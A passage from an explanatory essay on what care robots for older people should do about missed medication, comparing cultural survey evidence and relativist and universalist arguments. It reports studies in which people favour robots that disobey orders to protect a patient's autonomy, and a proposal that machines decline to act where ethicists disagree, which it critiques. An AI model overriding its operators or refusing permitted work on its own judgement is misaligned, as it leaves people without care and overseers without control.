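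Blackhall and colleagues think that contact with English-speaking society changed people's views. That would explain the answers about telling the patient, but people who already favoured openness may also have found it easier to mix with English speakers. The answers about life support suggest that a family can come to accept telling a patient the truth without accepting that she should decide alone.

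The study is limited because it used quotas instead of a random sample, covered only one part of California and is more than thirty years old. Two-thirds of the Korean Americans had lived in the United States for over ten years, so even in 1995 their answers were uncertain evidence about Korea.

### How quickly such views can change

Telling patients the truth is a recent norm even in American medicine. Blackhall and colleagues cite a survey published in 1961 in which 90% of doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. A machine trained on doctors' judgements in 1961 would have hidden the diagnosis, and almost every doctor in 1979 would have disagreed with it.

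Doctors outside Asia also withheld diagnoses. Blackhall and colleagues review studies from the 1980s and early 1990s which found that doctors in Spain, France, Japan and Eastern Europe rarely told patients they had cancer and usually informed the family instead. In a Greek survey, only a third of people thought patients should hear the truth about a terminal illness.

Hayashi and colleagues describe a slower change in Japan. They suggest that Western ideas that arrived after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, and especially the constitution adopted under American occupation after the Second World War, gradually increased respect for people's own medical decisions. They also note that earlier research on the subject had questioned medical staff rather than ordinary Japanese people. Asking only professionals can mislead researchers in any country, because a doctor may be used to telling the family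 first without knowing whether patients like it.

### The case for the family, and the case against

Supporters of the family-centred view don't regard it as disrespectful to the patient, though it can seem so to others. An Italian oncologist cited by Blackhall and colleagues said that relatives and doctors protect a patient from bad news because making decisions alone, while very ill and with little medical knowledge, is isolating and burdensome. Some Chinese and Ethiopian families fear that the truth would take away the patient's hope. Others may value family harmony more than any one member's independence. On this view, a daughter who deals with the doctors is doing her duty, and her mother is entitled to rely on her.

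On the other hand, a serious illness is hard to keep secret from someone who is getting worse. A patient who knows the truth can talk about her fears, receive comfort and choose the treatment that suits her. Relatives may also be wrong about what she wants, or have interests of their own.

The survey figures are evidence against the claim that everyone in a culture holds the family-centred view. Nearly half of the older Korean Americans thought that the patient should hear the diagnosis, and more than a quarter wanted the patient to decide about life support. A rule that leaves everything to the family would override these people's wishes in the name of their own tradition. The same argument applies to the European Americans, 35% of whom did not choose the patient as the main decision-maker.

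Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to be informed and take part in decisions, or would rather leave both to their family. They argue that insisting a patient decide for herself, when doing so goes against her deepest values, could be another form of the idea that the doctor knows best. A robot could similarly ask, before it gives its first reminder, "If you miss a tablet, who should know?"

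This is a good solution for most people, but it is not neutral, because it makes the family's authority depend on the patient's permission. Someone who thinks a family has authority in its own right will not accept that. If a doctor asks only after finding the cancer, the question may also reveal the diagnosis. This is less of a problem for a robot that reminds people about tablets, because it can ask everyone on the first day.

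### Values, rankings and requirements

Residents can disagree in much the same ways as the ethicists whose verdicts GenEth compares. They may differ over which values matter, how to rank them, or what a value requires in practice, and each kind of disagreement calls for a different change to the robot.

| What differs | One resident | Another resident | What the designer would change |
|---|---|---|---|
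| Which values they hold | Her daughter has a moral claim to know about missed tablets | Her daughter has no such claim | The list of duties |
| How they rank values | Avoiding a stroke matters more than deciding for herself | Deciding for herself matters more | The rule for choosing between duties |
| What they think a value requires | Respect means accepting her first refusal | Respect means asking again, because giving up on her would be neglect | The score of each action on a duty |

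People rarely seem to disagree completely about which values matter, at least at a general level. Researchers in 18 countries added up to six values that they thought Schwartz's questionnaire lacked, and every addition fitted one of the ten existing types. But the types are so broad that a daughter's duty to look after her mother's medicines could belong under benevolence, conformity or tradition. A robot may therefore lack a value that its user shares with most of the world.

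Questionnaires are best at measuring differences in how people rank values. Disagreement about what a value requires is harder to find, because people who use the same word may not notice that they disagree. Hanel and colleagues looked for such disagreement by asking 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, mostly students, to describe situations in which a given value was important. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. For creativity, 57% of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians.

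In a second experiment, 677 Brazilian and British students matched examples to values. For 86 of 137 examples, both groups clearly favoured the value the researchers expected. The groups differed greatly on only five. One was "living your own life and not following the crowd", which 83% of the British students matched with freedom and 84% of the Brazilians with self-discipline.

The evidence for differences between countries is weaker than these examples suggest. Answers varied so much within each country that few examples came from at least half of its participants, and none did in India. The researchers also had trouble understanding some of the Indian answers, which were in English. The experiments do show that people can agree on what a value means in general but think of different examples of it. Two residents of the same care home may have quite different ideas of how to show respect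 to an old woman.

A single survey answer can therefore have several explanations. A Korean American woman who wanted her family to decide about life support might have ranked harmony above independence. She might also have ranked respect for the patient first and thought that respect meant sparing the patient the decision. If a designer takes her answer as a low ranking for autonomy, the robot may override her on matters she wants to decide herself, such as when to get up, even though she only wanted her children to deal with the doctors.

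Ramanayake and Nallur's autonomy scores contain the same kind of assumption, since they fix what autonomy requires. If a firm let residents adjust the importance of autonomy but kept those scores fixed, it would address only part of the disagreement.

### Why a country's average is a poor guess about one resident

Blackhall and colleagues' figures can be used to calculate how much more often a robot would guess a person's wishes correctly if it knew her ethnic group. The table shows how often it would be right about the 800 participants if it guessed the most popular answer overall for everyone, and if it guessed the most popular answer within each group. Participants who did not favour telling the patient are counted as against it.

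| Question | Same guess for everyone | Separate guess for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Should the patient hear the diagnosis? | 72% | 73% |
| Should the patient hear that death is likely? | 54% | 62% |
| Who should decide on life support? | 49% | 57% |

Knowing the group helps, especially with the last two questions. But on those questions the robot would still be wrong about roughly four in ten people, and the survey found unusually large differences between groups. Knowing the group would help less for most values, where country explains 12% of the variance or less.

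These percentages also give every mistake equal weight. If a robot tells a daughter about a missed dose that her mother wanted to keep private, it cannot undo that. The harm from wrongly keeping quiet depends on the medicine, and with insulin it is more dangerous than wrongly telling. The most common preference in a country is therefore not always the best starting point, even for a robot that knows nothing else about a resident.

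National averages are also a weak guide in care homes because most of the people who contribute to them are much younger than the residents. In the World Values Survey, the answers of people born in 1946 or earlier overlapped by only 65% with those of people born after 1990 on the importance of excitement and novelty, compared with an average overlap of 84% between countries. An average for older people would be better, but it would still combine people who had spent their lives running a business with people who had always left decisions to a husband or a son.

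Averages are more useful for deciding what to ask than for predicting an individual's answer. Blackhall and colleagues wanted doctors to notice assumptions that usually go unspoken, and did not expect their figures to predict any one patient's attitude with certainty. A designer who has read the survey might have the robot ask about the family in its first conversation with each resident, whether European American or Korean American.

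Asking residents about their values doesn't always work. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to answer, and another may say what she thinks her daughter wants to hear. In those cases, what the resident said before she became ill, how she dealt with her doctors and what several people who know her remember would all be better evidence than the national average.

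## What older people, families and carers in different countries expect of care robots

Surveys about general values or cancer diagnoses give only indirect evidence of what people want from a robot, so researchers have also asked older people, relatives and care workers about robots directly. Their answers may be less settled than their views on, say, nursing homes, because most of them knew the robot only from a picture, a video or a short story.

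### A ranking with autonomy at the top

The European project ACCOMPANY developed a home robot for older people who live alone and think clearly but are losing strength and starting to forget things. The project used Care-O-bot 3, which can drive around a home and carry objects with its arm. The project's ethicists, Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, chose six values to guide the design: autonomy, safety, privacy, independence, social connectedness and *enablement*, which means helping people acquire or regain everyday abilities. They argued that autonomy should take priority whenever it conflicted with another value.

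Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, then compared this ranking with the views of people who might live or work with such a robot. Local facilitators ran 21 focus groups with 123 participants in the UK, France and the Netherlands. Older people, informal carers (such as relatives and friends) and formal carers (paid and trained) met in separate groups. They did not see the list of values. Instead, they discussed four stories:

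| Person | What the robot does, or might do | The conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie, 78, has leg ulcers | It reminds her to take antibiotics and prompts her to walk | Walking is uncomfortable, so she ignores the prompts and tells the nurse that she is moving more |
| Frank, 89, has one friend he talks to about fishing | It could encourage him to join an online fishing forum | His daughter wants this, but he says he is too old to make new friends |
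| Nina, 70, has become rude since a stroke | It withholds help until she says please and thank you | She wants it to do what she asks, however she asks |
| Louis, 75, falls about once a week and plays poker online | It could report every fall and block the poker site | His family wants both, but he says his falls and his money are his own business |

Most participants tried to avoid choosing between the values. Older people looked for compromises, such as Frank trying the forum once. Informal carers relied on persuasion. Formal carers preferred to negotiate, for example by letting Marie schedule her walks around a favourite television programme. If none of this worked, the older participants tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail. Informal carers expected to have to give in eventually. Formal carers also accepted that they could not force anyone, but they were less willing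 to make concessions.

Falls were the exception, because the predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if the person had told it not to. Most participants would have let Louis decide, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited and whom it called, but not whether it called anyone. A Dutch formal carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. A British formal carer would have told Louis that alerts were "the bare minimum" for continuing to support him at home.

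Draper and Sorell concluded that autonomy still generally came first, but that safety might matter more than they had supposed. The exception for safety affects many of the hard decisions in care, because they involve some risk of serious harm. Participants were vague about how much risk justified overriding someone, so a designer can't tell from their answers how many blood-pressure tablets Louis may skip before the robot reports it.

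They found reminders to take prescribed medicine fairly uncontroversial. They had more doubts about using a robot to discourage smoking, drinking or a poor diet, because they thought older people should be as free as anyone else to take risks with their health.

Participants disagreed about how hard a robot should push people. Some valued a machine that can keep repeating itself, while others feared that it would coerce people by wearing them down until they complied. Draper and Sorell suggest that a persuasive robot may be better than a persistent one, provided that it takes the person's reasons seriously. They point out that if someone dislikes walking in the rain, offering to get wet with her doesn't address her objection. Similarly, if a resident's tablet makes her dizzy, a robot that offers to keep her company while she takes it doesn't address the dizziness.

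Participants also judged the robot by the human role they gave it. They expected it to obey when they thought of it as a servant, but some objected to its helping Louis play poker when they thought of it as a nurse. A robot that reminds, fetches and chats has several such roles at once, so its user may reasonably expect it to obey at some times and to use professional judgement at others.

### Who may see the record

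Most participants accepted that health professionals might use the robot's data for treatment, but they worried more about relatives seeing it. One older participant in Britain thought that Louis's daughters-in-law should know about matters affecting his safety, but not about anything too personal. By contrast, nearly everyone in Blackhall and colleagues' survey wanted the doctor to tell the family about a cancer diagnosis. The cases differ in seriousness and in what the family has to do next, so the same person could hold both views.

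A Dutch formal carer liked the idea of a robot sending measurements straight to the doctor, because then patients "cannot cheat". Draper and Sorell disagree, arguing that people with robots should be as free as people without them to mislead their doctors about whether they follow advice. They think professionals should not use the robot's record to check a patient's honesty without her consent.

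Draper and Sorell make an exception for danger. By analogy with falls, they propose that the robot should raise an alarm if missed doses seriously threaten the user's safety. This is their own extension of the findings, since none of the four stories involved someone refusing medicine. They also see an advantage in a robot that reminds the user only after it detects a missed dose, because she first has a chance to remember for herself. Such a robot has to monitor her, which an alarm clock does not do.

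Draper and Sorell acknowledge that their stories were bound to draw out the six values, since they wrote them to make those values conflict. They also analysed the answers by role rather than by country, so the study can't show whether the three countries differed.

### Surveys in Japan, Ireland and Finland

Between November 2018 and February 2019, 528 people in Japan, 296 in Ireland and 180 in Finland answered a questionnaire about home-care robots. They were older people, family caregivers and home-care workers. They rated 11 statements about personal data and research from 1 (disagree) to 4 (agree), and Ide, Suwa and colleagues (2023) analysed the ratings in *Developing a model to explain users’ ethical perceptions*. The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

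| Statement | Japan | Ireland | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| With permission, robots may take photos or videos that identify the user | 2.67 | 2.34 | 2.37 |
| Health professionals may receive vital signs, such as blood pressure | 3.45 | 3.26 | 3.45 |
| Health professionals may use the user's location | 3.08 | 3.03 | 3.14 |
| Researchers may use blurred images and analysed data | 2.80 | 2.55 | 2.81 |
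| I want to help others by taking part in research and development | 2.92 | 3.12 | 2.95 |

Responses varied more with the kind of data than with the country. In each country, vital signs scored at least 0.78 higher than identifiable pictures, while the largest gap between countries on any of the 11 statements was 0.33. People in all three countries may therefore accept a robot that detects missed tablets with a sensor in the pillbox more readily than one that films them swallowing the tablets.

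Ide and colleagues looked for a single model of people's ethical perceptions using *confirmatory factor analysis*, which tests whether answers rise and fall together in the groups that researchers propose. Their final model has four groups: collecting personal information, using it for care, using it for secondary purposes, and taking part in research. They conclude that the model can explain ethical perceptions universally.

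A shared structure means that people who accept one use of their data also tend to accept similar ones, but people in different countries could still disagree about which uses are acceptable. The model's fit was poorer in Ireland, where one measure of error was 0.089, above the researchers' own limit of 0.08. None of the 11 statements covered whether relatives should receive the robot's information, which is one of the main questions in the medication dilemma.

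A second analysis of the same survey addresses that question more directly. In *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*, Ide, Suwa and colleagues (2024) looked for survey answers that predicted this willingness. Three did in every country: interest in news about robots, a positive impression of robots, and willingness to take part in research and development. The first two are not very informative, since people who like robots will naturally be more willing to use one.

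Other predictors appeared in only one country. Convenience and help with moving around were predictors in Japan, and design was one in Finland. In Ireland, people who valued a robot that would notify family members and support staff of an unexpected change were more willing to use one. Valuing such alerts did not help to predict who would use a robot in Japan or Finland, though people there may still have wanted them.

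### Is Japan naturally fond of robots?

In Japan, 77% of respondents were open to using home-care robots, compared with 70% in Ireland and 53% in Finland. Ide and colleagues doubt the popular explanation that Japanese culture disposes people to like robots. They argue that the Japanese government, industry and universities have promoted robots, and that society has been trying to make its culture friendlier to them. News about robots may also be meant to increase demand.

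Their survey can't show whether promotion affects people's views, because it did not measure how much promotion they had seen. But if it does, views should be able to change within a few years, and in Finland they did. Turja, Taipale and colleagues (2021), in *Positive Turn in Elder-Care Workers’ Views Toward Telecare Robots*, questioned the same Finnish elder-care workers in 2016 and 2020 about robots for care at a distance. The workers' average rating of the robots' usefulness rose from 5.3 to 6.8 out of 10. When asked whether using care robots fitted their personal values, they most often answered "somewhat incompatible" in 2016 and "totally compatible" in 2020.

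Workers who came to see robots as more compatible with their values also came to see them as more useful. Neither greater experience with robots nor stress from the COVID-19 pandemic explained the change in perceived usefulness. Turja and colleagues suggest that government programmes promoting robots may have contributed, along with more realistic ideas of what robots can do. The panel members had volunteered for a follow-up, and about a fifth of them changed in the opposite direction. Even so, the Finnish answers in the three-country survey were given during a period of change and may already be out of date.

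The three national samples also had different proportions of home-care professionals and older people. In the 2024 analysis, home-care professionals made up 60% of respondents in Japan, 33% in Ireland and 39% in Finland. Older people made up 33% in Japan, 62% in Ireland and 58% in Finland. Some of the apparent difference between Japan and Ireland may therefore be a difference between people who provide care and people who receive it. Ide and colleagues had too few respondents to analyse each group separately.

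### Health workers in the United States, Mexico and Chile

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, avoided that problem by surveying only people with a background in health care, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched videos of four robots, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or helped patients to walk. Participants rated each robot on seven-point scales. The ethical judgement scale covered, among other things, whether the robot's behaviour was fair, morally right, and acceptable to the participant's family and culture.

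Averaged over the four robots, the ethical ratings were similar, at 6.0 in the United States and 6.2 in Mexico and Chile. Country group explained only about 1% of the variance, and the type of robot explained 1.6%. But when most people give scores near the top of a scale, the scale can't show much disagreement. The videos also showed robots at work, and it is easier to approve of a robot carrying supplies along a corridor than one reporting a patient for refusing medication.

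Participants' written answers showed differences that did not appear in the ratings. When US participants wrote about fairness, they tended to mean that software trained on biased data might discriminate against some patients. Those in Mexico and Chile mostly meant that some people and hospitals could not afford a robot. If a robot reports missed tablets, for example, a US nurse might want to know whether it reports black residents more often than white ones, while a Mexican nurse might ask whether a public hospital could buy one. A designer who knew only that both groups valued fairness would not know whether to check the software for bias or lower the price.

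Both groups worried about confidentiality, but US participants regularly mentioned HIPAA, the federal law that protects health information, while the others generally did not mention a specific law. Both groups were also sceptical about using robots with children and psychiatric patients, who might not understand what the robot was and could be frightened by it.

These comparisons have limits. The researchers pooled Mexico and Chile, so the results don't show whether affordability was equally important in both. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and health workers who use it are probably more comfortable with technology than many of their colleagues. The written questions were optional, and the survey included no patients.

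Caregivers who have used a machine can also differ on the moral issues it raises. In one set of experiments, professional caregivers tried remotely operated robotic arms designed to help with bedside nursing. In interviews afterwards, the German caregivers asked whether trust between two people would survive and worried about the dignity of individuals. The non-German caregivers generally judged the arms by a collective idea of the care relationship. Treating all non-German caregivers as one group hides any differences among them, much as pooling Mexico and Chile does.

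### Family duty among Arab caregivers in Israel

The strongest opposition came from people who saw care as a personal duty. For *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, AboJabel and Abo-Rass (2025) interviewed 20 Muslim adults in northern Israel who spent an average of 27 hours a week looking after a parent. The parents needed help with activities such as washing, dressing or eating. The researchers excluded people caring for someone with dementia. The interviews began with a story about Dahlia, a 70-year-old widow with diabetes and high blood pressure, whose three children use a robot that does chores, fetches things, entertains her and reminds her to take her medicines.

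Eighteen of the 20 rejected the idea for any task, even for a few hours. "A piece of metal doesn't take care of one's mother," one daughter said. Their main reason was that parents devote their lives to their children, who should look after them in return. They saw leaving a parent to a robot as abandonment. They thought that children should share the work among themselves. If the children could not, the interviewees preferred a paid carer or even a nursing home to a robot, because the parent would still have human company. They also feared that the robot might break down or give the wrong medicine, and that the children would visit less.

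Yet participants were positive about monitoring sensors. They seem to have objected to machines that take a child's place, not to technology in general. If so, a small device that alerts a daughter when her parent misses a pill might be welcome because it helps her do her duty, while a robot that handles the problem without her might offend. The interviewers did not ask about this, but it would be worth testing.

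AboJabel and Abo-Rass recommend programmes to teach families about the technology and reduce their negative attitudes. Most of the interviewees had never heard of care robots, so better information might well ease their fear of malfunctions. It is less clear that information would change the mind of someone who believes a son owes his father his presence, because this belief does not depend on a mistake about robots. AboJabel and Abo-Rass partly recognise this, since they want the programmes to avoid conflict with families' cultural values.

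Twenty short interviews cannot establish what Arab families in Israel think, let alone Arabs or Muslims elsewhere. Some participants may also have wanted to sound dutiful. Nobody interviewed the parents, and some might prefer a robot to relying on a tired daughter for care.

### Nationality and personal values

Collectivist values may help explain this opposition, but they predict differences between people in the same country much better than differences between countries. AboJabel and Abo-Rass describe an earlier survey of a representative sample of Jews in Israel, in which people with a more collective orientation viewed robot care more negatively than those with a more individualistic one, and thought worse of relatives who used it. However, they also cite several studies in which family caregivers in East Asian societies, which are often called collectivist, welcomed robots.

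Londoño and colleagues cite a study by Marchesi and colleagues, which found that people's own cultural values predicted their social inclusion of robots better than their nationality did. The finding needs repeating with questions about care, because someone who readily includes a robot socially may still not want it to report her missed tablets. Londoño and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants from the United States and China differed in how much autonomy they wanted a robot to have, so nationality may still help predict what people expect.

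### Residents, relatives and staff

People in the same building also often disagree. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a robot in one nursing home that would find residents, remind them of therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. The researchers recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, participants first said what mattered to them at each stage, then chose the three most important of 14 values printed on cards.

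Zhong and Schmiedel identified 22 values, eight of which did not appear on the cards. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality (attention to each person's needs and preferences), trust and safety. They mentioned autonomy much less often but may still have thought it important, since it came up mostly when they discussed a resident who refused therapy, while safety was relevant throughout the journey. How often people mention a value is a poor measure of how much weight it should have in a conflict.

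When the conflict did arise, every group agreed that the resident should have the final say, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. Therapists also wanted the robot to tell them when she refused so that they could step in. If staff applied the same view to medication, they would accept a resident's refusal but still expect the robot to report it. Ramanayake and Nallur, by contrast, score reporting a missed dose as a serious loss of autonomy.

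The word "respect" could mean different things to residents and relatives. Residents associated respect with being able to assert their rights and make their own decisions. Two of the three relatives thought that a respectful robot should also have some authority, as long as it was polite, because otherwise residents might not follow it.

Confidentiality was another problem. One resident trusted that anything they told the robot would stay private. Caregivers agreed in general, but made an exception for information about residents' physical and mental condition. If a resident tells the robot she is tired of taking tablets, she might think she is confiding in it, while staff might regard the remark as health information they need.

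Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which caregivers and medical staff responded similarly to one dilemma but differed on another. When an older person ignored a robot's medicine reminders, both groups reached similar decisions. In the other dilemma, a robot filmed someone in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff thought the robot should stop filming as soon as the person asked, while caregivers considered the observation necessary for their job.

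### Do roles matter more than countries?

People in different countries tend to accept robots that pass on vital signs, but they are more cautious about identifiable pictures, and they want robots to support human carers instead of replacing them. In ACCOMPANY's three countries and in Zhong and Schmiedel's nursing home, they also thought a capable person should usually be able to refuse after some encouragement. Disagreements are often about how much encouragement is acceptable and who should be told about a refusal, and people's views on this seem to depend a great deal on their roles.

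Staff and residents can expect different things of a care robot because staff in any country may have to answer for a stroke that follows weeks of missed tablets, while the resident has to live with the reminders and the side effects. Roles can matter even within one profession. In Turja and colleagues' 2020 survey, elder-care workers with managerial experience had about three times the odds of considering robots compatible with their values as those without it, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and fear of losing work to robots.

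But none of these studies properly compares the effect of role with the effect of country. That would require asking large groups of residents, relatives and staff in several countries the same questions. The ACCOMPANY groups came closest, but Draper and Sorell did not set out to count opinions. The Arab caregivers had the same role as ACCOMPANY's informal carers, yet most of them rejected robots altogether. On present evidence, role probably better predicts whom someone thinks a robot should inform, while culture may matter more for whether they want a robot to give care at all.

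### When a patient refuses medicine

Laakasuo, Palomäki and Kunnari (2023) tested one part of the medication dilemma more directly in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, using a field study with 30 people and four experiments with 2,150. Participants read stories in which a doctor orders a nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, to medicate a patient by force.

Participants were more willing to accept forced medication from the human nurse than from the robot. They also preferred nurses, human or robot, who respected the patient's refusal over those who followed the order to medicate. The findings did not depend on how competent the robot seemed, whether the patient lived or died, or whether the supervision was fully automated. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people want robots that can disobey an order to protect someone's autonomy. The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have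 morals?* adds that medical AI seems to need human sensitivity and empathy before patients will accept its decisions as readily as a person's. People could also have other reasons to distrust a robot that uses force, such as its inability to take the blame.

Forced medication is an extreme case. People who would never let a robot hold someone down may still be glad for it to call a nurse. ACCOMPANY's participants objected to a robot forcing Marie to move, but wanted a robot to raise the alarm when Louis could not get up.

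In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) asked 524 people to judge a health worker's response to a patient who refuses medicine. Each participant read one of eight versions, some with a human health worker and some with a robot. Whether the health worker was a human or a robot, participants considered it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal, and they saw a health worker who did so as warmer. But they saw one who overrode the refusal as more competent and trustworthy. A firm that chose between two versions of its robot based on customers' trust could therefore end up selling the one they considered less moral.

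### Accepting a robot without endorsing its ethics

Surveys of acceptance usually ask whether people like a robot, find it useful or would use it, which is a poor substitute for asking what it ought to do. In the three-country survey, Irish respondents were more open to home-care robots than Finnish respondents, but gave lower scores on seven of the nine statements about how robots and other people might collect or use personal data. Most of these differences were small, but they run in the opposite direction to what the Irish respondents' greater openness would suggest. In Finland, about a third of elder-care workers still saw a conflict between robots and their values in 2020, even though average ratings of the robots' usefulness had risen.

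People can also approve of a robot without expecting to use it. The health workers in Mexico and Chile gave the four robots slightly higher ethical ratings than those in the United States did, but their intention to use them in the next year or two averaged 3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the United States. Londoño and colleagues think high costs and unequal access may explain the gap.

People may also use a robot whose rules they think are wrong, which is more troubling. Many of ACCOMPANY's participants thought that someone who had agreed to have a robot should cooperate with it. Draper and Sorell also think it reasonable to hold users to such an agreement, as long as the users first learn what the robot can do, help decide which functions they want and know how to refuse them. They suggest a trial period, and a right for users in normal circumstances to stop particular relatives or professionals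 from seeing the data. If a user keeps breaking the agreement, someone should discuss the evidence with her before deciding whether to take the robot away.

How much such an agreement proves depends on the alternative. One older participant in Britain thought that Marie should pay some attention to her robot, but assumed that nobody had threatened her with a care home if she refused it. A British informal carer wanted users to sign that they were accepting the robot instead of going into a care home. Someone who signs on those terms may only mean that she would rather live at home. She might still believe that the robot should not tell anyone about her tablets, but researchers who asked only whether she would use it would count her as a supporter.

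## Whether a care robot should follow local values

People can use a care robot every day and still think its rules are wrong, so a robot's popularity in a place does not show that it treats people there as it should. Surveys about what a robot ought to do are better evidence, but they still record opinions, which can be mistaken. A firm that knows how most people in Osaka want a care robot to behave still has to decide whether its robots there should behave that way.

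### Two kinds of relativism

*Descriptive relativism* is the claim that moral views differ between groups. *Normative relativism* is the claim that people ought to treat each group by that group's own views. Good evidence supports the first claim on some questions, such as whether a doctor should tell a patient that she is dying. But the second claim does not follow from the first, because a view can be common in a place and still be wrong. Around 1960, for example, most American doctors kept cancer diagnoses from their patients. If local norms were right because they were local, the few doctors who told the truth would have been wrong to do so until the norm changed.

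Normative relativism needs another premise, usually that groups should tolerate each other's ways. The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that relativists cannot easily supply it. "Nobody should interfere with another society's values" is a rule for all societies, so anyone who believes it accepts at least one moral standard that is not local. A better way to defend local values is to start from a standard for everyone, such as respect for persons, and argue that it requires different conduct in different places.

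*Universalism*, the view that some moral standards hold for everyone, does not imply that all robots should behave alike. A robot that always informed the person its user trusted most would follow the same rule everywhere, but it would call one user's son and another user's neighbour.

One version of the medication dilemma helps compare the main positions. A clear-minded resident has skipped her blood-pressure tablet three days in a row and asks the robot not to tell anyone. In the community she comes from, most people think that her eldest son should know and should make the final decision.

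### The Andersons' argument from consensus

Anderson and Anderson are universalists. They argue that ethicists agree on which features matter and which action is right in many particular cases, and that a consensus is likely to emerge on most of what robots will do in elder care. They also expect people to disagree less about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another.

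The Andersons give a reason for this in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a paper in which eight machine ethicists and commentators each reply to critics of their field. They argue that people have evolved to favour themselves and their own group, but that someone who asks how a machine should treat us is not trying to improve her own position. They compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in society. Any of them might turn out to be the neediest, so they all have a reason to protect whoever is.

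This is plausible when everyone has the same interest, such as not being dropped by a robot. It is less convincing for the resident who wants her refusal kept private, because her son is also one of "us" and may feel badly treated if the robot hides it from him. Unlike the people in Rawls's thought experiment, he knows which role he has. The close agreement among the ethicists who took the Andersons' test does not settle the matter either, since there were only five of them.

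As a safeguard for the remaining cases, Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have not reached a consensus. They later went further, writing in Poulsen and colleagues' paper that a machine should not work autonomously in a domain where it might face such a decision.

A robot that declines to decide still affects the outcome. If it stops when ethicists disagree, nobody hears about the missed tablets. The resident wants that and her son objects to it, so stopping has the same effect as siding with her. If the robot refers the matter to a human, it has already told someone. Fabio Fossa, one of the paper's other contributors, also objects that machines that freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation would no longer be autonomous and would lose their appeal.

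The home could also withdraw the robot, but then she would have no reminders unless a care worker had time to give them. The Andersons argue that there are too few people to do this work, and that building machines to do it is ethically better than leaving it undone, provided the machines behave ethically. Another contributor, Erica Neely, argues that nobody expects humans to wait for ethicists to settle the principles, because humans are already in ethical situations and "have to do something". She argues that the same will be true of machines that people place in them.

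The safeguard works better if people make the decision earlier. On the robot's first day, the resident and a care worker could decide who should be told about missed tablets, and the robot would then follow their decision. Somebody would still have to choose a default for residents who never answered the question. This arrangement also settles only who decides. If the resident and the care worker disagree, ethicists have no consensus to guide them.

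### A common morality

Beauchamp and Childress, who proposed the four principles of medical ethics, offer a different basis for universalism. They hold that everyone committed to morality accepts certain general norms, such as not killing, not causing suffering, telling the truth, keeping promises and rescuing people in danger. They call these norms the *common morality* and present the four principles as part of it. Religious duties, professional codes and local customs belong to *particular moralities*, which add detail. A general norm gives little guidance until people *specify* it by working out who must do what in which circumstances. Two communities can specify the same norm differently without either being wrong.

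In the test case, the common morality does not allow the robot to promise the resident silence and then e-mail her son. But it does not clearly rule out either open reporting or silence, since people who side with the son and people who side with the resident can both accept that one should help people and respect them.

Beauchamp and Childress lean towards the resident. They regard making one's own medical decisions as a right, not a duty, so a patient may leave everything to her family. On this view, the family's authority comes from her, so a son has none if his mother has asked for silence. Someone who thinks a family has authority in its own right would say that Beauchamp and Childress present one society's specification of respect as common to all societies.

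The theory is also hard to test, because it covers only people who are committed to morality. If researchers found a society that rejected one of the norms, a defender could reply that its members lacked that commitment. Schwartz's finding that people in many countries rank benevolence first is some evidence that they share values, but it doesn't show that they agree on what a care robot should do about a missed tablet.

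### Imposing a majority's values

Ramanayake and Nallur start from evidence that people expect different behaviour from the same robot in different settings. They conclude that no single behaviour is appropriate everywhere, because imposing a majority's values on a group with a distinct ethos can be morally wrong. The evidence alone would not support this conclusion, which also depends on the claim that such imposition can be wrong. That claim is meant to apply to every majority, so it is not relativist.

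The claim is persuasive when a firm in one country chooses settings for people in another who had no say in them. It also applies within a country. An older Korean American woman in Los Angeles might live in a care home whose routines are designed for patients who decide everything alone. If she wants her children to deal with the doctors, she will have to keep explaining herself to the staff, and a robot designed the same way would make this worse.

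In the test case, however, it is unclear who would be imposing on whom. Keeping the secret would frustrate the expectations of the resident's community, but telling her son because most of that community would want it would impose the majority's values on her. A principle that protects minorities from majorities should also protect an individual who disagrees with her own community. This favours asking the resident what she wants over following her group.

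Defenders of group values can reply that some customs survive only if nearly everyone takes part, so a group that lets members opt out will eventually lose them. This is a serious argument about shared meals, festivals or funerals, but a weak one for having a robot tell a son about his mother's tablets, because other families can keep that custom whatever she does.

### A floor of rights

A mixed view sets minimum standards for everyone and leaves the rest to local or personal choice. Adam Poulsen, the first author of the joint paper, proposes this for care robots. He argues that robots should have only limited moral freedom because nobody has established absolute moral truths. Designers would build in safety first, and within those limits the robot would adapt its care to each user's values. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control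 if the user is about to hit someone.

Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, treats human rights as the moral minimum. He doubts that many people would dismiss the declaration of human rights as a fiction, so he concludes that we already have a small body of moral knowledge that robots should share. He thinks searching for absolute moral truths would more likely produce intolerance than consensus.

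The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *capabilities approach* offers a third kind of minimum standard, based on what people are actually able to do and be, such as having good health or planning their own lives. It holds that governments should bring everyone up to a threshold level of these abilities, but that people may choose not to use an ability they have. Someone with plenty of food, for example, may decide to fast.

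These floors would affect the resident's refusal differently:

| Floor | What it would probably mean for the refused tablet |
|---|---|
| Safety | The robot reports the refusal if the risk to her health is serious enough |
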